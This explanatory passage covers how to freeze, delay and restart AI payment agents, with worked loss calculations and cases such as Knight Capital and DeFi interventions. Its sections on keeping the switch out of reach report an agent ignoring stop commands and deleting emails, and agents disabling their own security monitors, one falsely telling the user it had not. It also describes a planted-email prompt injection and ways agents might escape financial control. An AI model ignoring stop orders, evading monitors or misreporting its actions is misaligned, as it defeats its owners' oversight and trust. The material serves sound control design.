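When nobody knows the cause, it makes sense to freeze the agent, its sub-agents and all their credentials first, and narrow the freeze later. Freezing the account the agent pays from also stops payments that bypass the agent's software, but it may stop payroll too. A company can avoid that risk by giving the agent its own account with only a day or two of spending money.

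### Keeping the switch out of the agent's reach

Telling an agent to stop is the simplest way to halt it, but this failed for Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, in February 2026. She had connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent lost that instruction during compaction, when software shortens the record of earlier conversation to fit what the model can process. It then kept going despite her repeated commands to stop.

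"I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote, as quoted by Fortune (2026). She had to run to the computer that hosted the agent and end the program there. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database records only an attempt to delete them.

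Yue's approval rule and stop command both depended on the agent to obey them. Ending the program worked because it didn't require the agent's cooperation. Even that may not be enough to stop payments, because many companies run software that restarts a crashed program automatically, and a bank will carry out a payment scheduled for Friday whether or not the agent is still running.

An agent may also weaken a control that it is technically able to change. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two such cases from internal coding work, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. One agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team. Another removed the monitor from a program, then told the user that it hadn't. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

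OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). It hadn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. Someone designing a freeze doesn't need to know which, because either kind of agent could switch off a freeze it had permission to edit. The agent's own report that the freeze was still on would be weak evidence.

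AESP therefore keeps the freeze in a separate program, which also holds the signing key and the spending rules. That program stores the freeze status where the agent can't change it, such as in a file that belongs to a different account on the computer. The agent can ask for a freeze to end, but the program accepts an order to freeze or unfreeze only with the owner's digital signature.

Wang states that this protection works only if the agent has no direct access to the signing functions and the owner's device is secure. Whoever controls that device can also lift the freeze. If only the owner's signature can start a freeze, an employee who notices a fault while the owner is on a plane can't freeze the agent. A company could add a second key that can freeze an agent but not unfreeze it.

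A bank or card issuer can also freeze payments. It declines them without relying on any software the company runs, so the freeze still works if the agent's whole computer is compromised. But the freeze covers only the bank's or issuer's own cards and accounts, and the company would need to place a separate order with each institution.

### Payments already in progress

AESP's freeze command rejects all of the agent's requests that are waiting for review, blocks new actions with an error message, and stays in force if the software restarts.

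A freeze should reject the waiting requests, even though most of them are fine, because they came from an agent that someone now distrusts and an approval given during the freeze could release a bad payment later. Little is wasted in the worked example, where about six cases are usually waiting or under review. The agent can propose the good ones again after the freeze, and they then go through fresh checks.

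A freeze can't recall what has already left. In AESP, this includes signed payments that the software has released, money in escrow (held by a third party or a program until the seller delivers) and allowances, which let someone else draw up to a set amount from the account. The owner has to cancel these separately on the blockchain or other system that moves the money.

| State of the payment when the freeze begins | What to do with it |
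|---|---|
| Waiting for review | Reject it |
| Approved but not sent | Cancel the approval |
| Scheduled with the bank for a later date | Cancel it, or have a person confirm it |
| Sent, but no reply from the bank | Look up its status before anyone tries again |
| Signed blockchain payment that the agent still holds | Move the money to a wallet the agent can't use |
| Allowance or advance mandate | Revoke it with whoever would honour it |

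Signed blockchain payments are especially hard to stop because a freeze doesn't cancel the signature. A hijacked agent that obtained a signature before the freeze could still send the payment to the network an hour later. AESP therefore continues to count signed but unsent payments against the budget.

A freeze can stop a purchase that has several steps partway through. In AESP, two agents can sign an agreement to trade, and the buyer's money then goes into escrow until delivery. The parties can cancel until the money enters escrow. After that, the buyer can only file a dispute, and a seller who has already shipped the goods has a fair claim to be paid. A company should therefore give whoever handles the freeze a list of open purchases and the stage each has reached.

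### Payments that must stay possible

A freeze can do harm if it blocks an insurance premium payment or an order that closes a losing position. Like AllPath's limits on order size, a freeze can exempt closing orders, provided that software can check that they only reduce risk. If the agent owns 500 shares, the software would allow an order to sell up to 500, which shrinks the position, but refuse an order to sell 800, which closes it and opens a new bet that the price will fall. The software also needs to enforce a minimum price, because a hijacked agent could otherwise sell all the shares to an accomplice for far less than they are worth.

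Most companies would do better to let people handle the exceptions. While the agent is frozen, a finance manager can pay an insurance premium or close a position with separate credentials. This works only if those credentials exist beforehand and the freeze doesn't cover them. The company also needs a current list of urgent payments that the manager can read without the agent.

On a larger scale, Tomašev and colleagues propose an emergency pause on all "non-essential" agent activity. Somebody has to define that term before the emergency. If owners can declare their own agents' work essential, the pause will stop very little.

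### Automatic freezes in tiers

A person can order a freeze after seeing something that no rule anticipated, such as a supplier phoning to ask why it has received the same payment nine times. But people sleep and take time to notice problems. A circuit breaker works at any hour, but it catches only faults that affect the number it measures. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some automated systems may need permission to stop agents, because only those systems can react quickly enough.

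Their proposed breakers respond in tiers to signs of trouble, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents or one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources. The mildest response raises transaction costs or limits how often particular fast-moving agents can act, and it can also apply to one part of a market. The most severe pauses the whole system apart from essential activity. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest quarantining agents and disabling risky functions, which would fit between the two.

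Tomašev and colleagues have in mind future economies of interacting agents, and they give no numerical thresholds. A small company could adapt the idea as follows:

| Tier | Possible trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 75 payments in 15 minutes, when 50 is normal | Return to the normal pace and alert someone |
| Restrict | Three new payees in ten minutes | Hold all payments to new payees and all instant transfers |
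| Freeze | The same invoice paid twice, or a payment without a valid approval | Stop the agent and its sub-agents |
| Pause | Two agents frozen within an hour | Stop all the company's agents and leave urgent bills to people |

Tiers reduce the harm from false alarms. If a busy morning triggers the first tier by accident, some payments go out a little later. The company can therefore set that tier to react to weak evidence and require strong evidence for the last one. A hijacked agent slowed to its normal pace can still steal $80,000 an hour in the example, so the alert has to reach someone who will act on it.

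### Breakers that trip too easily or never trip

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) shows how false alarms can add up. It describes a system in which agents with different owners carry out joint projects under rules recorded on a blockchain. The system freezes an agent if the agent uses tools more than 40 times in a task, if a task generates more than 120 messages, or if the agent's output differs too much from its own recent work.

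The last test converts each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures its distance from the average of the agent's last 20 completed tasks. If the distance is more than two standard deviations, the agent stops. Two scoring models from different companies have to agree, so one faulty model can't cause a freeze alone.

Ruan and Zhang expect a false alarm rate of about 2.28%, assuming the distances follow a bell curve, and plan experiments to check it. At that rate, a company that tested each of the worked example's 2,000 daily payments would get about 46 false alarms a day. Requiring two scoring models to agree would lower the number, perhaps to one a day if their mistakes were unrelated. But both models read the same text, so they would probably share some mistakes.

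By default, three of these freezes within 20 minutes trigger an emergency stop of the whole mission, although one passage in the paper puts the threshold at *more than* three. The threshold affects how often false alarms alone would stop the mission. Suppose the company runs each payment as a separate task, so that one freeze doesn't stop the rest, and false alarms occur at random at the full 2.28% rate. The chance of at least three false alarms in a given 20-minute period is then about 20%, and the chance of at least four is about 7%.

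An attacker could exploit the rule. As Ruan and Zhang point out, someone who can provoke three odd-looking but harmless events within 19 minutes can halt a mission without clearly breaking any rule. They propose three remedies:

- *A higher threshold for trusted agents.* The number of freezes needed for an emergency stop rises from three to as many as six with the agent's reputation. This makes the attack harder, but it also gives a trusted agent more room if someone hijacks it.
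- *A longer counting period after each emergency stop.* It doubles from 20 minutes to 40, then to 80. This seems to work against its purpose. With a longer period, an attacker can space the same three events further apart and still cause a stop.
- *Human correction.* People can mark a freeze as a false alarm, which removes it from the count. That helps only if someone reviews each freeze within minutes.

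The tests would also work poorly for payments. An agent that pays 50 invoices in one task could exceed the limit on tool use every time, while a duplicate of last week's packaging bill would pass because it looks like the agent's normal work. A breaker for payments should instead measure the amount sent per hour, the number of new payees, repeated invoice numbers and the difference between the company's records and the bank's.

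The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the losses the breaker prevents. Suppose a needless freeze costs the company $300 in staff time and late fees, and a timely one prevents $80,000 of losses. The company breaks even at about 267 false alarms for every real fault, so by that calculation it should set the breaker to trip very easily.

People's reactions to false alarms undermine this calculation. After dozens of needless freezes, staff may start lifting them without investigating, as users of coding agents approve prompts without reading them, or they may raise the threshold until the alarms stop. A breaker that trips 267 times for each real fault could then fail to protect against the real one. A more realistic limit is the number of freezes that someone will investigate properly, perhaps one or two a week.

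A breaker that never trips is hard to assess, because the agent may have behaved well, the threshold may be too high, or the breaker may have lost its connection to the payment data. AllPath's breaker never tripped during its trial, and any of these could be the reason. A company can narrow them down by running last year's payments through the breaker. If the highest hourly total was $130,000 and the breaker trips at $1 million, the threshold is too high to catch most faults.

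### Deciding how to restart

Restarting an agent can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. When AgentCity freezes an agent, it first saves the text the model was working from, its tool calls, its messages to other agents and any unfinished output. It stores a hash of this record on the blockchain, which makes later changes detectable. A company that uses payment agents should also save the bank's list of transactions, since the agent's own record may be wrong. The saved text could contain account numbers or passwords, so few people should have access to it.

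A panel of people then reviews the record and chooses one of four paths:

| Decision | What happens next | Effect on the agent | A payment example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The agent restarts the task from the beginning | None | A large but genuine batch of invoices |
| Resume with changes | The panel corrects the instructions, and the agent restarts the task | A small loss of reputation | Unclear instructions about which currency to use |
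| Reassign | Another agent may take over the task | Loss of reputation and part of its deposit | An agent that keeps misreading invoices |
| End the mission | All work on the mission stops | Loss of reputation and part of its deposit | An attacker who controls the agent |

The choice requires the panel to say what caused the freeze, which a simple "unfreeze" button doesn't. But the first two paths need a change before they are safe for payments. If the agent had paid 30 of 50 invoices when it stopped, restarting from the beginning could pay those 30 again unless the payment software recognises their identifiers. A person should also compare the agent's list of completed payments with the bank's before the restart. If an attacker may have copied a key or card number, the company also has to replace it before lifting the freeze, which would otherwise restore the attacker's access too.

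None of the four paths brings an agent back gradually. Tomašev and colleagues call for safe resumption procedures and would allow full operation only after someone has classified the problem and, where necessary, contained it. For the agent in the example, a staged restart might look like this:

1. The agent proposes payments, but the software sends none. Staff compare the proposals with what they would expect.
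2. The agent may propose 30 payments an hour, and a person reviews every one. This is as many cases as the three reviewers normally handle.
3. The usual review rules return, but with half the normal spending allowance.
4. The normal allowance returns the next day if nothing else has gone wrong.

The second stage runs at 15% of the agent's usual pace, so it should be short and begin with the most urgent bills. Even if the agent restarts without stages, a one-hour freeze leaves 36 extra cases to review: six that the freeze rejected and 30 that the agent would have proposed in that hour at its normal pace. Three reviewers can together handle six extra cases an hour, so they would need six hours to catch up.

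One named person should be responsible for the decision to lift a freeze, even if others have to agree. Otherwise the agent may stay frozen for days because everyone expects somebody else to act, or restart because someone assumed a colleague had checked. That person shouldn't be the one who set up the agent or whose targets depend on it. AgentCity similarly bars people with ties to an agent in the mission from its panel. It requires at least five panel members for a decision and recommends seven, which is more than most finance departments could assemble.

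### Whether freezing should need fewer people than unfreezing

AESP requires the owner's signature both to freeze an agent and to unfreeze it. Some changes, such as raising a spending limit, also need extra approval. Lifting a freeze isn't on that list, even though it raises the amount the agent can spend from nothing to its full allowance.

Lifting a freeze by mistake can do far more harm than imposing one needlessly. In the example, a needless one-hour freeze delays 200 payments, while lifting a freeze on a hijacked agent could lose $100,000, its whole allowance, in the first hour.

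Availability also affects how many people should have to agree to a freeze. Suppose three employees can each respond immediately 70% of the time. If any one of them can order a freeze, someone is available 97% of the time. If two have to agree, enough people are available only 78% of the time. When lifting a freeze, delay matters less and mistakes matter more. If each employee has a 2% chance of wrongly lifting a particular freeze, the chance that at least one will do so is about 6%. The chance that at least two will is about 0.1%, provided they judge independently.

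The case against making freezes easy to trigger is strongest when a freeze affects other people. A disgruntled employee, or an attacker with one stolen password, could halt a platform that thousands of businesses use to pay their suppliers. Some businesses might miss payroll, and traders might be unable to close losing positions. The platform may also lack the legal right to stop those payments.

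The number of people needed to trigger a freeze should depend on how much it stops. Any one of several employees should be able to freeze a card, a payee or one of the company's own agents without having to justify it first. If a company disciplines people for honest false alarms, staff will look for a colleague's agreement before they act, and a freeze will soon require two people in practice.

One person could still start a freeze of a whole platform, but a second should have to confirm it within, say, 30 minutes. If nobody does, the freeze could shrink to the agents under suspicion and let the others resume. It shouldn't end completely, since the fault may be real.

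Lifting a freeze should require two people if the company has them, and one of them should have checked the bank's records directly. Consumers and sole traders have no second person, but a short compulsory delay and a list of the payments the agent will make next would at least prevent them from lifting a freeze without thinking.

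## How fast a freeze takes effect

A freeze can stop only payments that aren't yet final. Its latency has three parts:

- *Noticing* lasts from the first bad payment until a person or a program sees that something is wrong.
- *Deciding* lasts from then until someone orders the freeze.
- *Propagating* lasts from the order until every bank, card issuer and program that could still release a payment has applied it.

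To stop a fault's first bad payment, the company has to complete all three before that payment becomes final:

noticing + deciding + propagating < delay before the payment is final

Later payments are easier to stop because they become final later. If the freeze has a latency of 45 minutes and payments become final after 30, it misses those the agent submitted in the first 15 minutes and stops the rest. For a fault that produces bad payments at a steady pace, the loss is therefore

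money in bad payments per hour × (latency − delay before finality)

with both times in hours. If the delay is longer than the latency, the loss is zero. The formula assumes that the freeze cancels payments that are waiting to go out as well as blocking new ones.

### The worked example

Suppose a faulty update makes the agent pay suppliers for orders the company has cancelled. Every payment is wrong, but each is below the $1,000 review limit, so no reviewer sees it. The agent still pays out its usual $80,000 an hour by instant transfer, which is final immediately.

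The company takes 30 minutes to notice the problem and 10 to decide on a freeze, which then takes 5 to propagate. In those 45 minutes, 150 payments worth $60,000 leave the account. If the company's software held every payment for 30 minutes before sending it, only the first 50 would be sent before the freeze, and the loss would be $20,000.

| Change to the freeze | Latency | Loss with no delay | Loss with a 30-minute delay |
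|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 minutes | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Notice in 10 minutes | 25 minutes | $33,300 | $0 |
| Decide at once | 35 minutes | $46,700 | $6,700 |
| Propagate at once | 40 minutes | $53,300 | $13,300 |

A minute saved at any stage is worth $1,333, but noticing is usually the best place to look for savings because it takes the most time.

The 30 minutes might come from a clerk who compares the bank's records with the company's orders once an hour. A fault can begin at any point between two checks, so the clerk notices it after 30 minutes on average and 60 at worst. In the worst case the company loses $100,000 without the delay and $60,000 with it. The average loss with the delay is $22,500, slightly more than the table shows, because spare time when the clerk notices early doesn't reduce the loss when the clerk notices late. If the clerk checked every ten minutes, latency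 would never exceed 25 minutes and the delay would stop every bad payment.

Software can check that often, but it has to measure something that the fault changes. Here the agent's pace, payees and amounts all look normal, so a circuit breaker that counts payments per hour would never trip. One that compared each payment with the list of open orders would trip on the first faulty payment. If nobody notices until a supplier asks about the money three working days later, about $2.4 million has already gone, and a half-hour delay in the freeze makes almost no difference to the loss.

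The delay also protects less against an attacker, who has no reason to keep a steady pace. A hijacked agent with the earlier allowance of $100,000 an hour could submit payments for the full amount in the first minute. With a 30-minute delay, those payments become final by minute 31, 14 minutes before the freeze takes effect. To protect against a fast attack, the delay has to be longer than the whole latency.

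### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012, Knight Capital, an American brokerage, took 45 minutes to stop a fault even though it had more than an hour's warning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the American securities regulator, explains the delay.

Knight had installed new code on its order-routing system in the last days of July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it. The old code no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. On August 1, while processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. The firm lost more than $460 million.

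The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending automated emails that named the error. It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Soon after the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell which system was responsible. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If these had built up in that account at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in about a second, but the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent the orders.

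Knight was also slow to decide to stop trading. It had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too.

The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. For a payment agent, the guidance could be that anyone who sees two payments that nobody can explain freezes the agent before looking for the cause. The SEC also criticised Knight for responding too narrowly to earlier errors. In October 2011, the firm lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data in the live market. It fixed that system without checking whether others could also send bad orders.

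### Halting within 35 seconds

The last stage can be fast. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The system covers the company's research workloads, which include training and evaluating agents. If the system itself goes down, model output also stops.

Alerting staff and checking the alert can take much longer than carrying out a freeze order. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed its new monitoring tools to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

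If each stage took as long as these targets allow, payments would stop about an hour after detection. At the worked example's rate, about $81,000 would go out in that time, less than $800 of it in the last 35 seconds. A company with similar alert times would therefore save almost nothing by making the freeze command faster.

Under OpenAI's rule, an unresolved alert leads to a pause, and that feature is worth copying. In many companies, an alert that nobody resolves has no effect. A payment company could go further and hold all outgoing payments as soon as an alert arrives, then use the ten minutes of decision time to work out whether to release them. This would cut the latency in the example from 45 minutes to 35. Each false alarm would delay good payments by about ten minutes, which is less harmful than the needless hour-long freeze considered earlier.

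Halting a model's output doesn't cancel payments that have already reached a bank, so how fast a company's freeze takes effect would also depend on how quickly its bank acts.

### Who can act fastest

The best data on real freezes comes from decentralised finance, where people trade and lend through programs on blockchains. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) covers 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. It verifies the timing and outcome of 52 interventions and groups them by who had the power to intervene.

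| Who could intervene | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average containment success | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of special keys | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% | $0.55 billion |
| An appointed committee | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% | $0.88 billion |
| A vote or similar community decision | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% | $0.17 billion |

The times are shorter than full latencies because they are measured from the first credible alert, which leaves out most of the time spent noticing the problem. The 2022 theft of $625 million from the Ronin Bridge, which moved tokens between blockchains, went undetected for six days. A company that took 30 minutes to notice a fault and then acted as fast as the key holders, in 30 minutes, would have a latency of an hour and lose $80,000 in the example.

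Votes are the slowest method and have the highest success rate, but the 87.8% is an average of scores for five very different cases and doesn't show that votes are good at stopping thefts. In one case, thieves took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The operators who confirm Sui's transactions quickly froze $162 million of it. A vote later authorised the return of the money, with 90.9% of the voting stake in favour. The case counts as a vote with 73% success, although the operators had already contained the theft.

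Elem and Talmon regard committees as the "sweet spot" between speed and accountability. Nine cases are weak evidence for that, and committees may have faced easier incidents. Differences between incidents also complicate the paper's claim that faster action saves more money. Key holders acted fastest but had the lowest success rate, perhaps because they often respond to thefts that are over within seconds.

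Individual cases show other ways to lose time:

- *Several systems to stop.* In October 2024, an attack on the lender Radiant Capital began at 15:46 UTC. Its council had paused the service on every affected blockchain by 17:40, almost two hours later, and removed the compromised key holders by 22:10. The loss was about $50 million.
- *A freeze that has expired.* Balancer, a trading service, had built some of its pools so that nobody could pause them after a set date. When an attack came in November 2025, the team paused the newer pools but could do nothing about the older ones.
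- *An incomplete freeze.* During the same attack, Sonic Labs froze suspected attackers' accounts within two hours, but 78.5% of the funds still got away because the freeze didn't block every kind of authorisation.

Of the 601 incidents in which someone could in theory have intervened, fewer than 50 accounted for about 80% of the money lost. A company that judges its freeze by the average response to small incidents could therefore miss a weakness that matters only in a rare, very large one.

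Elem and Talmon turn speed into a cost that a designer can compare with others:

expected cost = standing cost + sum over possible faults of [chance of the fault × (time to contain × damage per unit of time + disruption from the freeze)]

Giving somebody the power to intervene reduces trust, even if they never use it. This loss of trust matters for a public blockchain but hardly at all for a company that freezes its own agent. A freeze can also harm everyone else it affects.

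By the formula, if requiring a second person's agreement delays a freeze by 20 minutes, the company in the example loses another $26,700 in each real fault. That equals the cost of 89 needless freezes at the earlier estimate of $300 each. One person should be able to freeze the agent alone unless requiring a second would prevent at least that many needless freezes for every real fault.

Elem and Talmon treat disruption as a single shock that doesn't grow with the length of the freeze. This assumption fits payments badly because a frozen payment agent delays 200 more payments every hour, and the harm increases as bills fall due.

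### What a built-in delay costs

A company can also have its own software hold every payment for a fixed period, which leaves more time for a freeze. Unlike a payment in a review queue, a delayed payment goes out automatically when the period ends, unless someone has frozen the agent. The delay takes no reviewer time, but it helps only if people or software are checking for faults during it.

In the example, each minute of delay saves $1,333 per fault, up to 45 minutes. A longer delay saves more only if the fault takes longer than usual to notice.

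With a 30-minute delay, 100 payments worth $40,000 are waiting at any moment. Most suppliers won't notice the delay, since an invoice due on Friday can be paid at 2:30 p.m. instead of 2 p.m. If 1% of the 2,000 daily payments arrive too late for some purpose, such as holding a hotel room, and each late one costs the company $10, the delay costs $200 a day. It saves $40,000 whenever the fault occurs, so it is worth having if the company expects the fault more than once every 200 working days.

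Exempting those 20 urgent payments would remove most of the cost. The loss from the fault would rise only from $20,000 to $20,400, because the exempt payments are such a small part of the flow. People have to choose the exempt payees in advance, though, because if the agent could decide which payments were urgent, a hijacked agent would mark every payment as urgent.

A delay doesn't suit every type of payment. A card issuer has to answer a merchant's checkout within seconds, and a share price can change a lot in half an hour. If the company exempted all card payments from the delay, which make up a quarter of the flow in the earlier mix, the loss would be $30,000. It could instead delay giving the agent a one-time card number, but a fare or discount might expire first.

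ACH transfers often need no added delay. If the bank won't send its file of transfers for four hours, a freeze that takes 45 minutes to take effect can still stop all of them, as long as the bank accepts cancellations until the file is sent. But a transfer that the agent submits ten minutes before the cutoff can be cancelled for only ten minutes. The company could therefore add its delay only to instant transfers, stablecoin payments and ACH transfers submitted close to the cutoff, regardless of its bank's power to delay payments.

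### Revoking an agent's authority on a blockchain

On a blockchain, revoking an agent's authority is itself a transaction, which takes time to become final. A payment the agent has already submitted may execute first. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mandatory delay on large transactions so that the owner's revocation can take effect before they execute.

In their example, Alice has authorised an agent to make trades of up to $50,000. Any trade above $10,000 waits for 64 blocks before it can execute. At 12 seconds a block, that is about 13 minutes. A revocation takes about 20 blocks, or four minutes, to become final. Counting from the block in which the agent submits a $50,000 trade, the possible outcomes are:

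| Alice sends the revocation at | It is final at | The trade can execute from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 5 | Block 25 | Block 64 | The system refuses the trade |
| Block 43 | Block 63 | Block 64 | The system refuses the trade, with one block to spare |
| Block 50 | Block 70 | Block 64 | The trade may go through |

Ramil and colleagues give the first and last cases. Their formal proof treats a revocation sent at any time during the 64-block wait as early enough, but the last case contradicts this. Alice must send the revocation at least 20 blocks before the wait ends, which leaves her less than nine minutes to notice the problem and decide whether to revoke. She should also allow for revocations that take longer than usual.

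This is the same condition as for any other freeze. The 64 blocks are the delay before finality, and the 20 blocks are the propagation time. The company in the worked example needs 40 minutes, or 200 blocks, to notice and decide, so it would need a wait of more than 220 blocks, about 44 minutes.

Trades of $10,000 or less don't have to wait at all, so this threshold, like a review limit, needs a cumulative limit alongside it.

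Alice acts on an alert triggered by a change in the agent's response time, measured over 30 days. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that a long measurement period delays detection, while a short one produces more false alarms. If the alert takes days to appear, a 13-minute wait protects only the trades the agent submits around the time Alice revokes its authority.

Stored permissions can add further delay. To avoid checking the blockchain before every small action, Ramil and colleagues let software check the agent's authority once and save the answer for a short, fixed period. Revoking that authority triggers a message that cancels the saved answer, but if the message is lost, the agent keeps its authority until the answer expires. Ordinary payment software often saves permissions this way too. If it saves them for 15 minutes, the company should expect a propagation time of up to 15 minutes,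 even if the freeze button responds instantly.

### When the payment is already final

After a bank transfer is final, the company can still ask the recipient's bank to freeze the money before the recipient withdraws it. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has a team that makes such requests for fraud victims. In 2024, it acted on about 3,000 cases, and banks froze roughly two-thirds of the $848 million involved. That rate covers only the cases the team took up, so a typical victim's chances are probably lower. It is also a poor guide to mistaken payments to honest suppliers, where there is no fraud for the bank to act on.

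Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens too, but not instantly. AMLBot's *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals* reports a delay between starting a freeze on the stablecoin USDT and the freeze taking effect, which was 44 minutes in one case. Any issuer that needs several people to sign has to wait for the last signature. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that on the Ethereum blockchain between 2017 and August 2025, at least 7.3% of sanctioned USDT addresses and 18.7% of those holding USDC, another stablecoin, were already empty when the freeze took effect. For a company that pays in stablecoins, delaying a payment before it is sent is more dependable than asking the issuer to freeze the tokens afterwards.

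## Who may hold or freeze an agent's payments

A company can freeze its own agent without asking anyone. Once a payment has left the company's software, the company needs a bank, card issuer or stablecoin issuer to stop it, and any of these can also act on its own initiative. Contracts and laws determine who may act and who bears the loss, and most of those laws were written before agents could make payments.

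### What each party can see and stop

Suppose an attacker sends an email with planted instructions to the agent in the worked example, and the agent pays $900 to a fraudster posing as the packaging supplier. The payment is below the $1,000 review limit.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The instruction and the bank statement | The agent's mandates, cards and accounts | Often the loss itself |
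| Firm running the agent | What the agent read and what it proposed | Any payment that goes through its software | Its contract with the user |
| Developer of the AI model | The text sent to the model, if the developer hosts it | The model's output, for one customer or for all | Usually little, if the loss is purely financial |
| Bank or card issuer | Payee, amount and account history | Payments from its own accounts and cards | Unauthorised payments by consumers, and its own errors |
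| Asset issuer | Every address that holds its tokens | Transfers of those tokens | Its terms, and court orders |
| The state | Reports from banks and victims | Payments at any institution it can give orders to | Decisions that a court can usually review |

In the worked example, the company is both the user and the firm running the agent. It is best placed to catch the fraud because it can compare the email with the supplier's records, while the bank sees only a $900 payment to a new account.

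The developer can cut off the company's access to the model, though payments already scheduled with the bank would still go out. If the company runs the model on its own computers, the developer cannot see the payment or stop the agent.

After a payment leaves the company, the parties that can still hold or freeze the money know the least about why the agent sent it. The company can reduce this problem by agreeing with its bank in advance who may request a freeze, which number to call at night and what evidence the bank will want.

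### Denton's proposal to use payments as a control

Peter Denton, who works on payments operations at the Bank of England, proposed in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) that access to payments serve as a revocable control on AI agents in general. The proposal appeared on a blog where the Bank's staff publish their own views, and it isn't Bank policy.

Many proposals for controlling AI focus on the chips that developers need to train large models. Denton argues that this leaves out how developers can make a trained model much more capable by giving it tools. Money is one such tool. With it, an agent can hire people for tasks it can't do, advertise to influence opinion, or buy computing power to copy itself. Access to payments, unlike the model's training, can be withdrawn later.

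Payments also suit this purpose because regulators can measure them and because a small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems handle most of them. Governments already use those institutions to enforce sanctions and rules against money laundering. Denton lists five measures that could extend the same approach to agents:

- compulsory registration of wallets that agents control
- stricter management of the software interfaces that agents use to reach payment services
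- limits on the purpose, number or value of an agent's payments
- flags for unusual payments, with a way to escalate them
- powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations

People's own accounts would work as they do now, so the financial system would have two tiers. Denton leaves open who would run it. A central bank might hold the emergency powers that affect financial stability while consumer regulators register wallets, or a new authority could do both.

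Registration would help with the packaging fraud. If the bank knew that an agent had sent the $900, it could hold the agent's first payment to any new account without inconveniencing customers who pay by hand. The emergency powers need much more work, since Denton doesn't define a high-risk situation or say what evidence would justify using them.

Denton also argues that an AI system without access to finance can't act at a meaningful scale in today's economy. This is too strong, because an agent could steal computing power instead of buying it, or persuade a person to pay on its behalf.

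### Whether agents could escape through crypto

An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can pay others without a bank, but Denton argues that most important purchases, such as labour and supplies, still involve the regulated financial system. Agents also have to use an exchange to convert crypto into ordinary money. Even decentralised networks tend to concentrate around a few exchanges and stablecoin issuers, which can serve as control points.

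An agent that pays ordinary businesses in tokens depends on companies that can intervene. A packaging supplier, for example, wants dollars in a bank account, so an exchange has to convert the tokens, and it can refuse. If the agent pays in a major stablecoin, the issuer can usually freeze the tokens as well.

Holding or freezing payments works less well for an agent that both earns and spends crypto. Such an agent could trade data and computing through x402 and might never need an exchange. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it. Stablecoin freezes can also come too late. Wu and colleagues found sanctioned addresses that were already empty.

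Registration would also be hard to enforce, because a wallet's address doesn't reveal whether a person or a program controls it, and a program can create a new wallet in less than a second. Companies with something to lose would register their agents, but attackers wouldn't. Denton accepts that enforcement would be imperfect and aims only to create enough friction. By that standard, the proposal could work for agents that companies use openly. It would hinder an agent built to evade control but couldn't be relied on to stop it.

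### American banks let agents look but not pay

In October 2026, several large American financial firms imposed a blunter control of their own. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, describes the policies of three banks:

- *Citigroup* doesn't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there. Customers can still give certain data-sharing services limited, read-only access.
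- *Bank of America* is restricting agents while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise. It believes a person should approve money leaving an account.
- *JPMorgan Chase* will keep outside agents out until it has finished its own tools for protecting customers.

The brokerage Charles Schwab took the same position. It was blocking Muse, an assistant that Meta launched in September, dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

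The banks say they limit agents mainly because they can't tell what the customer wanted. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that many customers give an agent their username and password, which breaks the bank's terms. The agent then looks like the customer to the bank. In Daly's *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, which sets login standards, says limits are right until agents carry credentials that prove who authorised them and for what.

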